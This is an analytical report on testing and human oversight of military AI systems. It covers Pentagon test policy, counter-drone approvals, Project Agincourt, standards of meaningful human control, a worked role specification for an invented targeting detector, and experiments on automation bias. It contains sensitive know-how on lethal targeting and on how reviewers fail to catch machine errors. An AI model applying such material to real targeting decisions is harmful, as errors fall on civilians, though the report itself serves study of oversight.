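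The office's coverage of faster programmes is thin. The letter, again citing GAO, reports that in February 2026 the office oversaw 15 of roughly 110 efforts in the "middle tier", a purchasing route for rapid prototyping and fielding. Staff told GAO that the services could use this route to avoid some tests. The office also removed its annual reports from public view in 2026. According to Military Times' *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns* (2026), an official explained that adversaries could use AI to compile profiles of US weaknesses from the reports. Knowing that a detector has never worked in snow, for example, would help an enemy. However, the law requires an unclassified version, and outsiders now find it harder to notice when testers have left something out.

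Testing can be faster without being reduced. In December 2025 GAO compared Pentagon test policies with the practices of companies that bring complex products to market quickly. According to MeriTalk's *GAO Flags Gaps in DOD Testing Policies*, those companies involve testers early, test in short, repeated rounds, get user feedback throughout and use digital twins (computer models of a particular product). For the invented detector, a tester who joined at the requirement stage could have asked for flights over snow before the engineers finalized the dataset. The Pentagon accepted seven of GAO's 13 recommendations in full and five in part. According to the letter to Hegseth, the Pentagon had acted on none of them by August 2026.

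### Reusing approvals for counter-drone systems

On 28 September 2026 Hegseth signed a memo to speed up the approval of counter-drone systems. If another service or agency has already cleared a configuration, use case or test result, officials must use that documentation to speed up approval for commanders who face the same threat, according to ExecutiveGov. When tests indicate low or manageable risk, officials are to issue interim or time-limited approvals while longer paperwork continues. The services may not repeat a weapons safety review of a system whose configuration and use case are unchanged, unless a material change adds a new risk, according to *Department of War Accelerates Counter-UAS Employment to Defend American Airspace Sovereignty*, an announcement carried by The St. Kitts Nevis Observer.

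There is a strong case for skipping a second review that would only repeat the first. Unidentified drones have been flying over US bases, including Fort McNair in Washington (DefenseScoop, *Agencies agree to counter unauthorized drones without compromising civilian safety*, 2026), and a redundant review leaves such places unprotected for longer. The memo also leaves the rules on operational use unchanged.

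Whether earlier evidence answers the new question depends on what the question is. For a counter-drone laser, it might divide like this.

| Question | When evidence from the first base carries over |
|---|---|
| Can the power supply catch fire? | Same hardware, similar heat and storage |
| Can the beam endanger aircraft? | Similar air traffic and firing angles |
| Can the system tell drones from other objects? | Similar drones, birds, balloons and background |
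| Do operators check before they fire? | Similar training, rules and time pressure |

An engineer can settle the first row largely by inspecting the equipment. The other rows depend on the place and the people, which may change while the system and its configuration stay the same. For example, the radar in the hypothetical case was trained on fixed-wing drones. Its use case, protecting a site from small drones, stayed the same when the attackers switched to a drone with rotors. The switch was surely a material change, but an official could have treated it as one only by knowing what the radar had been trained on.

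In February 2026, US customs personnel on an Army base near El Paso fired a borrowed military laser at metallic party balloons that they mistook for drug cartel drones, according to *Defending the Homeland*, an opinion column in The Cipher Brief. They had not coordinated with the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which then temporarily closed the airspace around the city's airport. The column does not establish whether a sensor, software or human judgement was at fault. In November Hegseth nevertheless cited the southern border as proof that such lasers can be used safely alongside civilian aviation, DefenseScoop reports. One mistake does not prove that they cannot, but his claim would need a count of firings and errors to support it, and even a good record at the border would be weak evidence of safety at a base next to a busier airport. A new agreement between five departments partly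 addresses this, because the FAA will assess the safety of proposed systems and can restrict airspace.

The memo also requires an official who refuses a request to sign an explanation and send it to a central task force. Vincent (2026), in *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance*, reports that a version dated 5 November requires officials to record any delay or denial as a "risk of inaction". This is sensible if they also record the risk of acting. None of these accounts mentions a signed explanation for an approval, so officials may find it easier to approve a request when in doubt.

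The memo's own tools could reduce the problem. A base that inherits a file from elsewhere could receive temporary approval on the condition that it runs local trials before the approval expires. Sixty trials with local birds, balloons and aircraft, all without a false alarm, would bring the upper bound on the false alarm rate to about 5%. That bound is weak, but the base had no local bound before. Fire safety would not need a new test.

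### Project Agincourt and evidence from combat

Two days after the counter-drone memo, Hegseth created Project Agincourt to prepare a new Autonomous Warfare Command by October 2027. According to MeriTalk, the project's leaders, Owen West and Max Strasiser, told industry in a letter that no system will count as ready "on paper". They wrote that the military will use competitions, exercises and combat performance to decide which systems to buy in quantity and which to drop.

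This approach has advantages over a test range because in combat the enemy is really trying to win, the users are tired and the jamming is real. A combat result therefore covers several of the unknowns that engineers otherwise have to guess. West and Strasiser also recognise that evidence from one theatre may not apply in another. They cite the differences between the Pacific and Europe, and want the commanders in each theatre to choose their own mix of systems.

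Combat is a poor way to measure a system's performance, however, because missed targets leave no record and often nobody can inspect what a strike has hit. Units also send a system where they expect it to work, so its record describes favourable missions. Most importantly, a fault that first appears in combat can harm people near the target. A range test with an ambulance and a few parked buses could reveal some of those faults without hurting anyone.

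Competitions also have the selection effect seen in the 20 radar tests. Suppose 20 companies enter drones that each succeed in 70% of engagements, and every drone gets 20 attempts. The winner will typically succeed 17 or 18 times, and the buyer will believe its success rate is almost 90%. In the next exercise, the winner will probably fall back to about 70%. Luck affects the ranking more when each system gets fewer attempts.

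It is still partly unsettled who will run the tests. The National Law Review lists a joint task force for autonomous warfare as the body to watch for operational testing, training and deployment. A Senate bill would give a similar command its own operational test authority. Testers inside the command would know the work and could act quickly, but they would be judging systems that their own organisation wants to field. DOT&E was made independent to prevent that conflict of interest, but it now has fewer people to review the results.

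West and Strasiser's October letter gives no date for the start of operational testing. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reports that a memo of 30 November sets dates for guidance to the force, talks with Congress and the nomination of a commander, and keeps October 2027 as the date for initial operations. If testing starts late, the project will have to choose its systems after few trials. It could still run each winner through a second exercise with new scenarios and outside judges, and keep the results for each theatre separate. A commander in the Pacific would then know that a drone that won in Europe had never been tested in the Pacific.

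## Writing down the human role

If a drone has not been tested in the Pacific, a commander whose unit might take it there still needs to know what people should do when using it. International standards describe the human role in general terms, such as "meaningful human control". An analyst looking at a box the system has drawn on the video needs more exact instructions, and someone has to write them before anyone knows what the video will show.

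### Four standards for human control

The best-known standard, meaningful human control, requires people to keep real influence over the use of force and responsibility for it. The campaigner Richard Moyes coined the term when he called on the British government to regulate autonomous weapons, according to Wood (2026), who argues that such weapons can meet the standard. Moyes wanted people to control each attack, but his organisation gave little detail on what that would involve.

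Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018), in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, tried to supply the missing theory. They begin with the reasons why a person in the loop may not be in control. The person may have too little information or too few options, and may do no more than press a button when a light comes on. Someone with a real choice may still misunderstand what the system can do. The two philosophers then borrow an idea from work on moral responsibility, that people control an action if whatever produces it responds to reasons. From this they derive two conditions:

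- **Tracking:** the system responds to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and deploy it, and to the relevant facts around it.
- **Tracing:** people can always trace an outcome back to at least one person in the chain of design and operation, who had a proper moral understanding of what the system was doing.

Suppose a militia signs a ceasefire and the invented detector keeps drawing boxes round its gun trucks. The detector does not track the new reason to leave the trucks alone, but the analyst can compensate by rejecting the boxes. Tracing can fail without anyone making an obvious mistake. Suppose the engineers know that they had few images of snow but not that the brigade will use the detector in January, and the analyst who sees the snow does not know what they trained it on. If a strike then hits an ambulance, nobody in the chain knew that a detector trained on few images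 of snow was being used in snow.

Wood thinks that tracking requires too much of a machine. In his example, a thermostat keeps his office at a set temperature and has no information about a visitor who will fall ill in the cold, yet he still controls the heating. If he forgets to turn it up, he has been careless but has not lost control. This seems right for a thermostat, because its owner can predict what it will do, but it is less convincing for a detector in snow.

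The United States uses a different phrase, "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), a policy directive, requires designers to make sure that a weapon's commanders and operators can apply this judgment. The directive also sets out how officials can approve weapons that select and engage targets on their own, so the judgment may come before launch. CNAS (2023), a Washington think tank, notes that the phrase has not changed since the earlier directive and is central to the US position at the United Nations. Human Rights Watch (2023) and the Arms Control Association criticised the Pentagon for again leaving the phrase unclear.

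The criticism is fair, but other parts of the directive are more exact. The screen must show the system's status, which actions operators have to perform, and which the system will perform. Operators also need clear procedures for switching functions on and off. If a weapon cannot complete an attack within the intended time and area, it must break off or get further input from the operator. These requirements do not apply to unarmed platforms or to systems that are not weapons. The invented detector runs on video from surveillance drones, so it would fall outside the directive even though its boxes can lead to strikes.

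Government experts at the United Nations now use the phrase "context-appropriate human judgment and control". Wood suggests that some states had come to see the older term as too political. The new wording has the advantage of allowing for the different arrangements needed for a ship under missile attack and a drone over a town. It does not specify which features of the context matter, or how much control each requires.

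In *Meaningful Human Command*, Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues (2026) propose replacing control with command. They base this on mission command, a doctrine in many Western armies under which a commander states the purpose, the acceptable risk and the desired result, and leaves the method to subordinates. They would treat capable machines similarly, because constant supervision slows a system down and depends on a link that an enemy can jam.

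Their fictional example is a robot vehicle that carries a wounded soldier to hospital. The commander chooses a route and orders the vehicle to send a recommendation if a detour would add more than 5% to the journey. A fallen tree forces a detour that adds 7%. The vehicle's recommendation fails to get through, so it takes the detour without approval, and the commander approves it afterwards.

In this story, the machine gets more freedom when it loses the link. That is defensible for an ambulance, because waiting could kill the patient. If a weapon followed the same principle, an enemy could widen the weapon's authority by jamming its link. The commander could have avoided the problem by writing the exception into the order, for example by allowing detours of up to 10% whenever the link is down.

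Hepworth and colleagues also argue that responsibility cannot disappear, because a chain of human decisions always precedes the use of a system. The case of the ambulance in the snow shows a weakness in this argument, because several people made decisions but none of them knew enough to see the danger.

### Setting limits before launch

Under any of these standards, somebody has to decide whether a person must watch the system while it works. Wood argues that people can control a weapon by limiting it beforehand. His example is an anti-tank weapon that recognises targets by radar, engine noise and ground vibrations. It can tell tanks from cars but not from bulldozers or heavy farm machinery. A commander who knows this can keep it away from building sites, or launch it at night, when farmers are unlikely to be out but enemy tanks may still be.

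The commander can also restrict what counts as a target. Where both tanks and bulldozers are present, the commander could require confirmation from a camera as well as the other sensors. Operators can load a list of markings that identify objects the weapon must not attack. Hardware sets further limits, since a weapon with a range of five miles cannot hit a city fifty miles away, and a timer can switch it off after an hour. Wood concludes that people need to set the rules but do not have to supervise each shot. He adds that requiring direct control over every attack would rule out anti-missile systems that armed forces have used for decades.

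One such system, Goalkeeper, defends ships. According to *Designing for Meaningful Human Control in Military Human-Machine Teams* (van Diggelen, van den Bosch and colleagues, 2023), crews use its autonomous mode only in open water against fast incoming missiles, where targets are easy to identify and falling debris does less harm.

A simple formula shows how much such limits can achieve. For an invented tank-hunting weapon, let *r* be the number of civilian heavy machines that it meets per square kilometre per hour, *A* the area in square kilometres, *T* the time in hours, and *q* the chance that it mistakes such a machine for a tank. Then

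expected mistakes = *r* × *A* × *T* × *q*

With *r* = 0.02 and *q* = 0.5, a weapon that searches 50 square kilometres for six hours would make three mistakes on average. If the commander limits the search to 5 square kilometres and one hour, the average falls to 0.05. If only a tenth as many machines are out at night, launching this smaller search at night reduces the average to 0.005, or one mistake in 200 missions.

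Under these limits, the weapon covers a sixtieth of the area and time, so it will also find far fewer tanks unless the commander already knows roughly where they are. An armed force with poor intelligence will therefore be tempted to set wide limits, although it also knows the least about the civilians inside them.

### When the commander cannot foresee what the weapon will meet

One objection is that *r* is a guess. Bode (2025) points out in *Emerging Norms around Military Applications of AI* that the precise target of a loitering munition is unclear at launch. The anti-personnel models Bode examined can fly for 15 minutes to six hours and have ranges of 5 to 50 kilometres. A circle with a radius of 50 kilometres covers nearly 8,000 square kilometres. In six hours, refugees could fill an empty village in that area, or soldiers could surrender.

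Wood replies that nobody fully controls the outcome of any weapon. A soldier who throws a grenade into a building the enemy is firing from cannot be sure that no civilians are inside, but still controls the grenade. In his view, people control their actions and the limits they set, and they must take more precautions as the distance and delay before impact grow.

The formula partly supports him. If families fleeing at night on tractors make *r* ten times the commander's estimate, the expected number of mistakes rises from 0.005 to 0.05 with the tight limits and from 0.3 to 3 with the wide ones. Limits on area and time therefore reduce the harm from a bad forecast, even when they don't improve the forecast.

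The reply is weaker for *q*, the weapon's error rate. Gunners can measure how widely shells scatter and allow for it, but a commander has no comparable figure for a model tested in summer and used in snow. Wood requires users to understand a system well enough to foresee its results with reasonable confidence, and he excludes weapons that keep learning in the field. By his test, advance limits give a commander control only inside the operating envelope. Outside it, they are still useful because they cap the damage a poorly understood weapon can do, but this is a much weaker form of control.

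### What soldiers wanted in the TNO study

Advance limits and live supervision each have a weakness. Van Diggelen and colleagues explain that a person who decides in advance has more time to think but knows less about the situation than one who decides on the spot, when there may be no time to think. They recommend making as many moral decisions as possible beforehand and leaving room for last-minute changes.

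The researchers, from the Dutch institute TNO, explored this with eight soldiers for a Dutch defence ministry project. The soldiers walked on a treadmill through a virtual mission in a fictional country, where an explosion had hit a block of flats. In the scenario, teams of three soldiers and five unarmed, dog-shaped robots searched for victims and gathered intelligence on possible attackers. The researchers gave the robots abilities they expected real ones to have in about eight years. They also planned for times when a robot was out of sight or had lost its network connection. A week later, the soldiers returned for a workshop on the values at stake in such a mission.

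Several soldiers said that human control was important but should not add to their workload, as it would if they had to approve many of the robot's activities. They also felt less in control when the robot was out of sight and they didn't know what it was doing. At the workshop they pointed out that missions seldom go to plan, and the discussion led to the idea of detailed what-if scenarios with instructions for the robot. They wanted people to judge which victims to treat first. One practical reason to be careful about relying on the robot was that its cameras were 70 centimetres above the ground, so it could miss people whom a standing soldier would see.

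The team responded with new design requirements, including less communication between soldiers and robots and better information about where each robot was and what it was doing. These requirements are sensible, but the evidence for them is the opinions of eight people about unarmed robots at an early stage of design. The study did not compare different roles or measure whether the soldiers made better decisions, and a soldier might feel fully in control even with an out-of-date map of the robots.

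The complaint about workload is still relevant to the standards. If soldiers have to approve every movement, they may give important approvals no more attention than trivial ones. Whoever designs the role has to choose which decisions need a person and settle the rest beforehand.

### Eight fields of a role specification

Bode argues that human control is poor partly because nobody has clearly stated what the people involved are supposed to achieve. Their purpose may be to correct the machine, stop it in an emergency, slow decisions down or remain accountable. These aims can conflict, and an analyst who is supposed to slow decisions down will struggle if the brigade rewards speed. Bode wants states to spell out the aims and assign them to specific people throughout a system's life.

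A role specification is a written statement of the human role in one decision. It has eight fields: the decision, the person, the information shown, the minimum time, the authority to refuse, the action available, the fallback if the link or person is lost, and the conditions that end permission to use the system.

The order should state the human's decision as a single question. If it says only to "review nominations", one analyst may check whether a vehicle is military and another whether the box around it is in the right place. The order should also name the post responsible for the decision and the training it requires, and the duty log should record who held that post. Without these details, investigators cannot trace an outcome to anyone who understood the decision.

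The information has to let the person disagree with the machine. Wood worries more about decision-support systems than about autonomous weapons on this point, because a person who sees the recommendation first may defer to it instead of deciding. He supports this with argument rather than measurement, but designers can easily guard against the problem by showing the video before the box. The minimum time matters just as much. Van Diggelen and colleagues warn that people who have to make a decision without enough time or information become scapegoats for faults in the design.

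Authority and action need separate fields because a person can have one without the other. An analyst may have a "reject" button but get into trouble for using it, or may have permission to stop an attack but no way to reach the drone.

The last two fields cover situations in which the arrangement can't continue as planned. The fallback applies when equipment or staff are suddenly unavailable, such as when the picture freezes or an analyst has to take shelter. The conditions that end permission apply when equipment and staff are working normally but the evidence for the system no longer fits the situation.

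### Writing for an unknown setting

Whoever writes the specification does not know the country, season or enemy, but does know what people will be able to see once they arrive. The human role can therefore depend on observable facts. For example, anyone watching the video can apply the rule "stop if there is snow on the ground". "Stop if the detector becomes unreliable" is a poor rule because an analyst cannot see when that happens.

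| Unknown at the time of writing | Fact that people can observe | Invented change in the role |
|---|---|---|
| Weather | Snow on the ground, or visibility below 800 metres | The boxes are off and analysts watch plain video |
| Civilians | Vehicles loaded with household goods | A second analyst must agree before a box goes forward |
| Enemy adaptation | A confirmed decoy in the past week | A closer flight must come before acceptance |
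| Communications | No new video frame for five seconds | Nobody can accept a box |

Some changes, such as the militia's switch to white pickups, leave no visible sign. An expiry date helps because somebody then has to ask regularly whether the labels still mean what they did.

The specification also needs a default for when nobody knows whether a condition holds. A restrictive default gives the system the narrower permission. If the weather report is missing and the picture is too dark to show the ground, the analyst treats the ground as snow-covered. A weapon that leaves its agreed area or runs out of time breaks off the attack. The US directive also allows it to get further input from the operator, but if the enemy has jammed the link, it can only break off.

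An enemy who learns of this default can use jamming to stop attacks, but a default that removes a weapon's limits when it is jammed would be worse. In a few settings, inaction is more dangerous. For example, a ship that switches off its missile defence whenever a data link fails may lose its crew. The author can write a wider permission for such a case, with its own limits, but should do so before the mission and not leave the machine to infer it from the commander's general purpose.

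Continued use outside the operating envelope needs a new decision. The Department of Defense has a version of this rule for autonomous weapons, which requires a new senior review of a modified weapon if its algorithms, missions, environment, targets or expected countermeasures "substantially differ" from those that officials approved. People can disagree about what "substantially" means, so it helps if the specification lists specific changes, such as snow, netting or a new camera. A tired analyst then doesn't have to decide whether the difference is large enough. An official may approve the new use, for example by extending permission to light snow after a week of local tests.

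### The completed specification for the invented detector

For the analyst who checks the detector's boxes, the eight fields might read as follows.

| Field | Invented entry |
|---|---|
| Decision | Does the video show that the vehicle in the box is military? |
| Person | The duty analyst, who has trained on this detector and is less than four hours into a shift |
| Information shown | Twenty seconds of video without the box, then the box; the age of the picture; the error rates that testers measured in these conditions |
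| Minimum time | One minute per box and at most 45 boxes an hour; a box that has waited ten minutes lapses |
| Authority to refuse | The analyst may reject any box without giving a reason, and nobody may order the analyst to accept one |
| Action available | Accept, reject, mark "cannot tell", request another pass, or withdraw an accepted box before the strike |
| Fallback if the link or person is lost | Nobody can accept a box, and accepted boxes that have not led to a strike need a new check |
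| Conditions that end permission | Terrain other than dry farmland; snow, netting or visibility below 800 metres; a new camera, model version or rules of engagement; 30 days without renewal |

The information field deliberately leaves out the detector's confidence score. As the earlier example showed, a box with a score of 90% can be as likely to be wrong as right, and the analyst has no way to correct for this. The error rates from testing are less precise about any one vehicle but less likely to mislead.

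The time limits follow from the expected traffic. If the road's 1,000 vehicles pass in three hours, the detector draws 135 boxes, or 45 an hour. At one minute each, checking them takes 45 minutes of every hour, which leaves the analyst some time to rest or look twice. If the enemy adds the 100 decoys from the earlier example, the detector draws 225 boxes, and each hour of traffic needs 75 minutes of checking, which is more than one analyst can do. Under the specification, the extra boxes wait and then lapse, so the brigade misses some real vehicles until it finds a second analyst. Without the limit, the analyst would probably spend less time on each box, and more decoys and civilian vehicles would get through.

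One minute is a starting guess. The army should replace it with a figure based on tests of how many wrong boxes analysts catch at different speeds. The army also needs a separate specification for the officer who may order a strike, because an analyst who accepts a box judges only that the vehicle looks military. The officer has to decide whether attacking the vehicle is lawful and worthwhile, and needs to know who else is on the road and how long ago the analyst last saw the vehicle.

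### Compared with "keep a human in the loop"

If a brigade replaced the whole table with an instruction to keep a human in the loop, the result might be the same on a clear summer day with a rested analyst, but it would differ when those conditions changed.

At the error rates from the earlier snow example, the analyst would wrongly accept 60 of 900 civilian vehicles, compared with 15 in clear weather. A brigade with only the bare instruction could use the detector all winter and still comply, because a human approves every box. Under the specification, permission to use the detector ends with the first snow on the ground, and the analysts go back to plain video. They will miss some military vehicles and make mistakes of their own, but the detector will not add false alarms that they can no longer judge properly.

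The bare instruction also gives no guidance when the picture freezes, when the analyst is called away or when an officer orders faster work. An analyst under fire will not consult the written specification's eight-row table, so training and a short checklist have to cover the parts that people need at once. An officer can ignore the specification too, but if the log shows that an analyst accepted 135 boxes in five minutes, an investigator can establish that the brigade broke the one-minute rule. The same analyst would have complied with the bare instruction.

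## How well people catch the machine's errors

Human review makes a system's nominations more accurate only if reviewers reject wrong ones more often than right ones. A duty log can show that an analyst spent a full minute on each nomination, but not whether the analyst noticed the errors. Researchers have begun to measure how well people catch errors, in studies with soldiers and with tasks that resemble targeting. In some experiments people resisted most of the bad advice they received, but in others they followed random advice more than half the time.

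### From alert to record

An analyst's review of the invented detector's output begins when a box enters the queue. The screen shows twenty seconds of video without the box, then adds it. The analyst compares the vehicle with what a military one should look like and with any other news about the road that day, such as a report of a convoy. The analyst then accepts or rejects the box, and the software records the decision, the time it took and the images on the screen.

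The analyst cannot catch some errors because software has removed the evidence before the alert arrives. War on the Rocks (2026) describes ordinary automation bias as a commander seeing several plausible targets and picking the wrong one because the system recommended it. But if software has already filtered the options, the commander may not know there was a choice. Similarly, if the detector cropped each clip tightly round the vehicle to save bandwidth, the analyst would not see the families walking behind it.

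Time limits how much of the evidence on the screen the analyst can use. An article on The Cove, an Australian Army website, describes commanders who must answer for AI target recommendations "on a clock that closes in ninety seconds", although they neither built nor reviewed the system. Ninety seconds is long enough to rewatch a clip but probably too short to send the drone back for a closer look. IAPS's *AI Decision Support Systems* also argues that such recommendations are hard to verify independently under time pressure.

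A heavier workload leaves less time for each case. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) cites a finding that the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps, using Maven, needed only twenty people to match an Iraq war targeting cell of over 2,000. Many of the people no longer needed probably did work that software does better, but some may have called units to check whether reports were true.

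An analyst's check on a detector is weaker when both depend on the same data. Dust that hides an ambulance's red cross from the detector also hides it from the analyst. A second report of a military vehicle at a crossroads doesn't independently confirm the first if both came from the same drone.

Rank can affect the decision. A corporal who would reject a doubtful box when working alone may accept it when a major is waiting behind the chair. War on the Rocks attributes such failures more to institutions than to software, because doctrine, command climate and personnel evaluations determine whether people treat judgment as a duty or a delay. If a brigade praises the shift that accepts the most boxes, analysts will learn to accept them, and the record will still show the human decision that the rules require for each box.

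### The errors left after review

Let *e* be the share of nominations that are wrong, *c* the catch rate (the share of wrong nominations that the reviewer rejects), and *f* the share of right nominations that the reviewer rejects by mistake. Of all nominations, a share *e*(1 − *c*) is wrong and gets through, and a share (1 − *e*)(1 − *f*) is right and gets through. The share of approved nominations that are wrong is therefore

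*e*(1 − *c*) / [*e*(1 − *c*) + (1 − *e*)(1 − *f*)]

On the invented road with 1,000 vehicles, the detector draws 135 boxes, 45 of them wrong, so *e* is one third. If the analyst mistakenly rejects 5% of the correct boxes, the averages are as follows.

| Catch rate | Wrong boxes accepted | Right boxes accepted | Share of accepted boxes that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 4.5 | 85.5 | 5% |
| 60% | 18 | 85.5 | 17% |
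| 20% | 36 | 85.5 | 30% |
| 5% | 42.75 | 85.5 | 33% |

In the last row, the analyst rejects right and wrong boxes at the same rate, and the accepted boxes are as unreliable as the detector's own output. The log would still show about seven rejections and might give the impression of a careful analyst. Dividing the wrong approvals by the right ones makes the reason clear:

odds of error after review = odds of error before review × (1 − *c*) / (1 − *f*)

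If *c* equals *f*, the last factor is one and the review doesn't change the share of approvals that are wrong. An analyst who rejected 60% of all boxes at random would have a catch rate of 60%, but a third of the approvals would still be wrong. A catch rate therefore means little unless the army also knows how often its reviewers reject correct nominations.

By the same formula, a second analyst who works independently, with the same 60% catch rate and 5% wrongful rejections, reduces the share of approvals that are wrong from 17% to 8%. But if this analyst sees the same dusty video, knows that a colleague has accepted the box and catches only 20% of the remaining errors, the share falls only to 15%.

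The same review leaves more errors where military vehicles are rarer. On the road where only 20 of 1,000 vehicles are military, 53% of approvals would be wrong even if reviewers caught 60% of the machine's errors.

If a very accurate system makes only 10 wrong nominations in 1,000, the analyst who catches 60% of errors stops six of them but also discards about 50 correct nominations, and a commander short of targets may want to drop the review. The analyst would probably also catch a smaller share of the errors. Kahn and colleagues cite a review of earlier experiments in which people accepted more errors from automation that was consistently accurate than from automation whose accuracy varied. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) similarly warns that organisations use AI only where it is very good at its task, which makes its remaining errors hard for an overseer to detect.

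### Experiments with advice people could check

Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, tested 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants had seven or ten seconds to decide whether a partly hidden aircraft belonged to their own country or to an enemy. In most rounds they then received a recommendation, labelled as coming from an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The researchers chose at random whether the recommendation was correct.

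Participants changed their answer in 23% of the rounds with advice. When the adviser was an AI, Horowitz and Kahn's model gives a rate of 20% for people who knew least about AI, 25% for those with moderate knowledge and 16% for those who knew most. They conclude that a little knowledge makes people overconfident in the technology.

These rates include people persuaded by correct advice, so they measure the influence of advice rather than how often people failed to catch errors. Many participants also had good reason to doubt themselves. In the practice rounds, which had no time limit, they averaged 2.65 correct answers out of five, hardly better than guessing between two options.

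In 2025, Kahn and colleagues gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier sample who were no older than 25 and had attended university. In the five easier rounds, participants could check the aircraft's wings and tail against a guide. When the AI was wrong in these rounds, cadets had an estimated 8.3% chance of switching to its answer, compared with 18.2% for the others.

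Participants caught the AI's errors less often than the roughly 92% and 82% that these figures might suggest. The calculation seems to include rounds in which participants had made the same mistake before the AI advised them, so they had no right answer to abandon.

The study also reports that cadets failed to follow correct advice in 44% of trials, about the same as the public. The researchers call this algorithm aversion, a tendency to distrust a machine even when it is right. More likely, most of these cadets already had the right answer and had no reason to switch. The AI was right in about half of the 516 trials, so if all 229 cases were rejections of correct advice, cadets ignored nearly nine in ten correct recommendations, which is hard to believe.

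Cadets switched nearly twice as often when the researchers described the adviser as extensively tested (8.5% against 4.6%). Kahn and colleagues regard this as well-judged trust, but in this experiment the advice was equally likely to be wrong under either description.

The comparison between cadets and civilians does not isolate the effect of military training. The cadets did much better in the practice rounds (77% correct against 52%), and the researchers surveyed them three years after the civilians, when many more people had used AI tools. The statistical model adjusts for practice scores but cannot separate what West Point taught the cadets from what they already knew. The result probably applies to young officers who are rested and have a clear picture, but it gives little information about a sergeant at the end of a night shift.

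People can accept bad advice even when their job is to check the evidence and they have it in front of them. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in medicine, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions from a simulated AI. The AI suggested the correct rating for each of the first ten, which established its credibility, and a wrong one for 12 of the other 40. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct, but only 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%.

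These radiologists were doing their usual work, so the finding may be more relevant to an intelligence analyst than a survey about aircraft would be. It also makes the 20% catch rate in the table look less pessimistic. The medical review warns against applying the figures directly to clinics, and combat differs even more from the study conditions. But the AI was wrong in 30% of the later cases, close to the one-third error rate of the invented detector, so the errors were not especially rare.

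### Experiments with advice people could not check

Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024), in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, had participants identify targets from memory. Participants saw eight aerial pictures for 0.65 seconds each, each marked with a symbol showing whether the people there were enemies or civilians. One picture then reappeared without its symbol, and participants had to remember whether it showed enemies or civilians. A robot agreed or disagreed with their answer at random. Participants could change their answer before deciding whether to fire a missile, and the researchers had reminded them that a mistake could kill children.

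In the first experiment, the 135 participants reversed their identification in 58.3% of cases where the robot disagreed. Their accuracy fell from 72.1% overall before the robot's advice to 53.8% in those cases. In the second experiment, held online, the 423 participants reversed their identification in 67.3% of such cases, and accuracy fell from 65.0% to 41.3%. The robot had told participants that it could make mistakes. Making it look and behave more like a person had only a small effect.

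Participants had some reason to follow the robot, because they could not look again and did not know that its answers were random. Those who switched to the robot's answer had rated their confidence in their first answer at about 49 out of 100, compared with 66 for those who kept theirs. The researchers state that the task does not resemble real military procedures, and participants did not have to be soldiers. The closest combat equivalent might be an operator who glimpses a target just before the video link fails.

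Both this study and the aircraft study asked people to commit to an answer before they saw the advice. That may limit a machine's influence, but it did not protect people much in Holbrook's task. The results may have differed because the cadets could check a wing shape, while Holbrook's participants could only consult their memory. The groups also differed in other ways, so this explanation is an inference from two experiments, not a measured effect of better evidence.

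### Soldiers who distrust the machine

The largest study of military personnel, by contrast, found no automation bias. For *Black Box Warfare* (2026), researchers built a replica of a real targeting system and tested it in two experiments on 2,015 Israeli military personnel, according to the abstract in Schneier on Security's *AI for Military Support* (2026). One of the researchers, Shereshevsky (2026), writes in *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* that participants approved strikes more readily when the information came from human intelligence officers than when it came from the system. The gap was widest when the strike would cause heavy collateral damage, and it disappeared when participants received more detailed information.

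That is good evidence against the assumption that soldiers approve whatever a computer suggests. But it does not provide a catch rate, because an approval rate does not separate right nominations from wrong ones. A reviewer who distrusts the system may reject more of both. In the formula, *c* and *f* would then rise together, and the share of approvals that are wrong might hardly change, although there would be fewer strikes. Shereshevsky himself describes the research as a single study with clear limitations.

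Suspicion of machines may also fade with familiarity. In *Robots in the moral loop*, Tossell, Kuennen and colleagues (2025) had 62 US cadets work for three months with either a robot or a human adviser in a simulated command centre. The cadets then chose how to divide deaths between soldiers and civilians in a fictional war, and their adviser recommended the option with the fewest deaths overall. Of the cadets with a robot adviser, 49% changed their choice, compared with 48% of those with a human. When the adviser then recommended protecting civilians, 28 of the 30 cadets who had changed their choice changed it again.

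The dilemma had no correct answer, so these changes do not count as missed errors. The study had only 62 cadets, so it could have missed a moderate difference between the two kinds of adviser. Still, a brigade that shows an analyst only one recommendation would worry that recommendations can move people one way and then back again. Tossell and colleagues suggest presenting the competing considerations together.

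### Cases from war

In 2003, two accidents with the US Patriot air defence system killed three people. Horowitz and Kahn trace them partly to failures in the system's automated tracking and in its means of telling friendly aircraft from enemy aircraft and missiles. The operators' attention was only part of the reason they did not stop these friendly-fire attacks. When an automated decision aid made an error, operators were already less likely to catch it because the organisation's established practice was to leave the system on its automated settings.

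People can also cause deaths by rejecting a machine's correct answer. In 1988 the cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's Aegis combat system had correctly identified a civilian airliner, but the crew, under extreme stress, replaced that identification with their own. When the invented analyst rejects a box, an attack becomes less likely, because the detector marks only military vehicles. If the detector also labeled civilian vehicles, wrongly rejecting one of those labels could lead to a strike.

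Israel's use of Lavender in Gaza is the most disputed case. The NZ Herald describes Lavender as a machine learning tool that gives a percentage score for how likely a Palestinian is to belong to a militant group. It also reports that an intelligence analyst vets recommendations before a senior officer adds them to the target list. Press accounts in 2024 described a far weaker check. A reader's comment below the Schneier post quotes *Black Box Warfare* on reports that many operators approved Lavender's suggestions in as little as 20 seconds.

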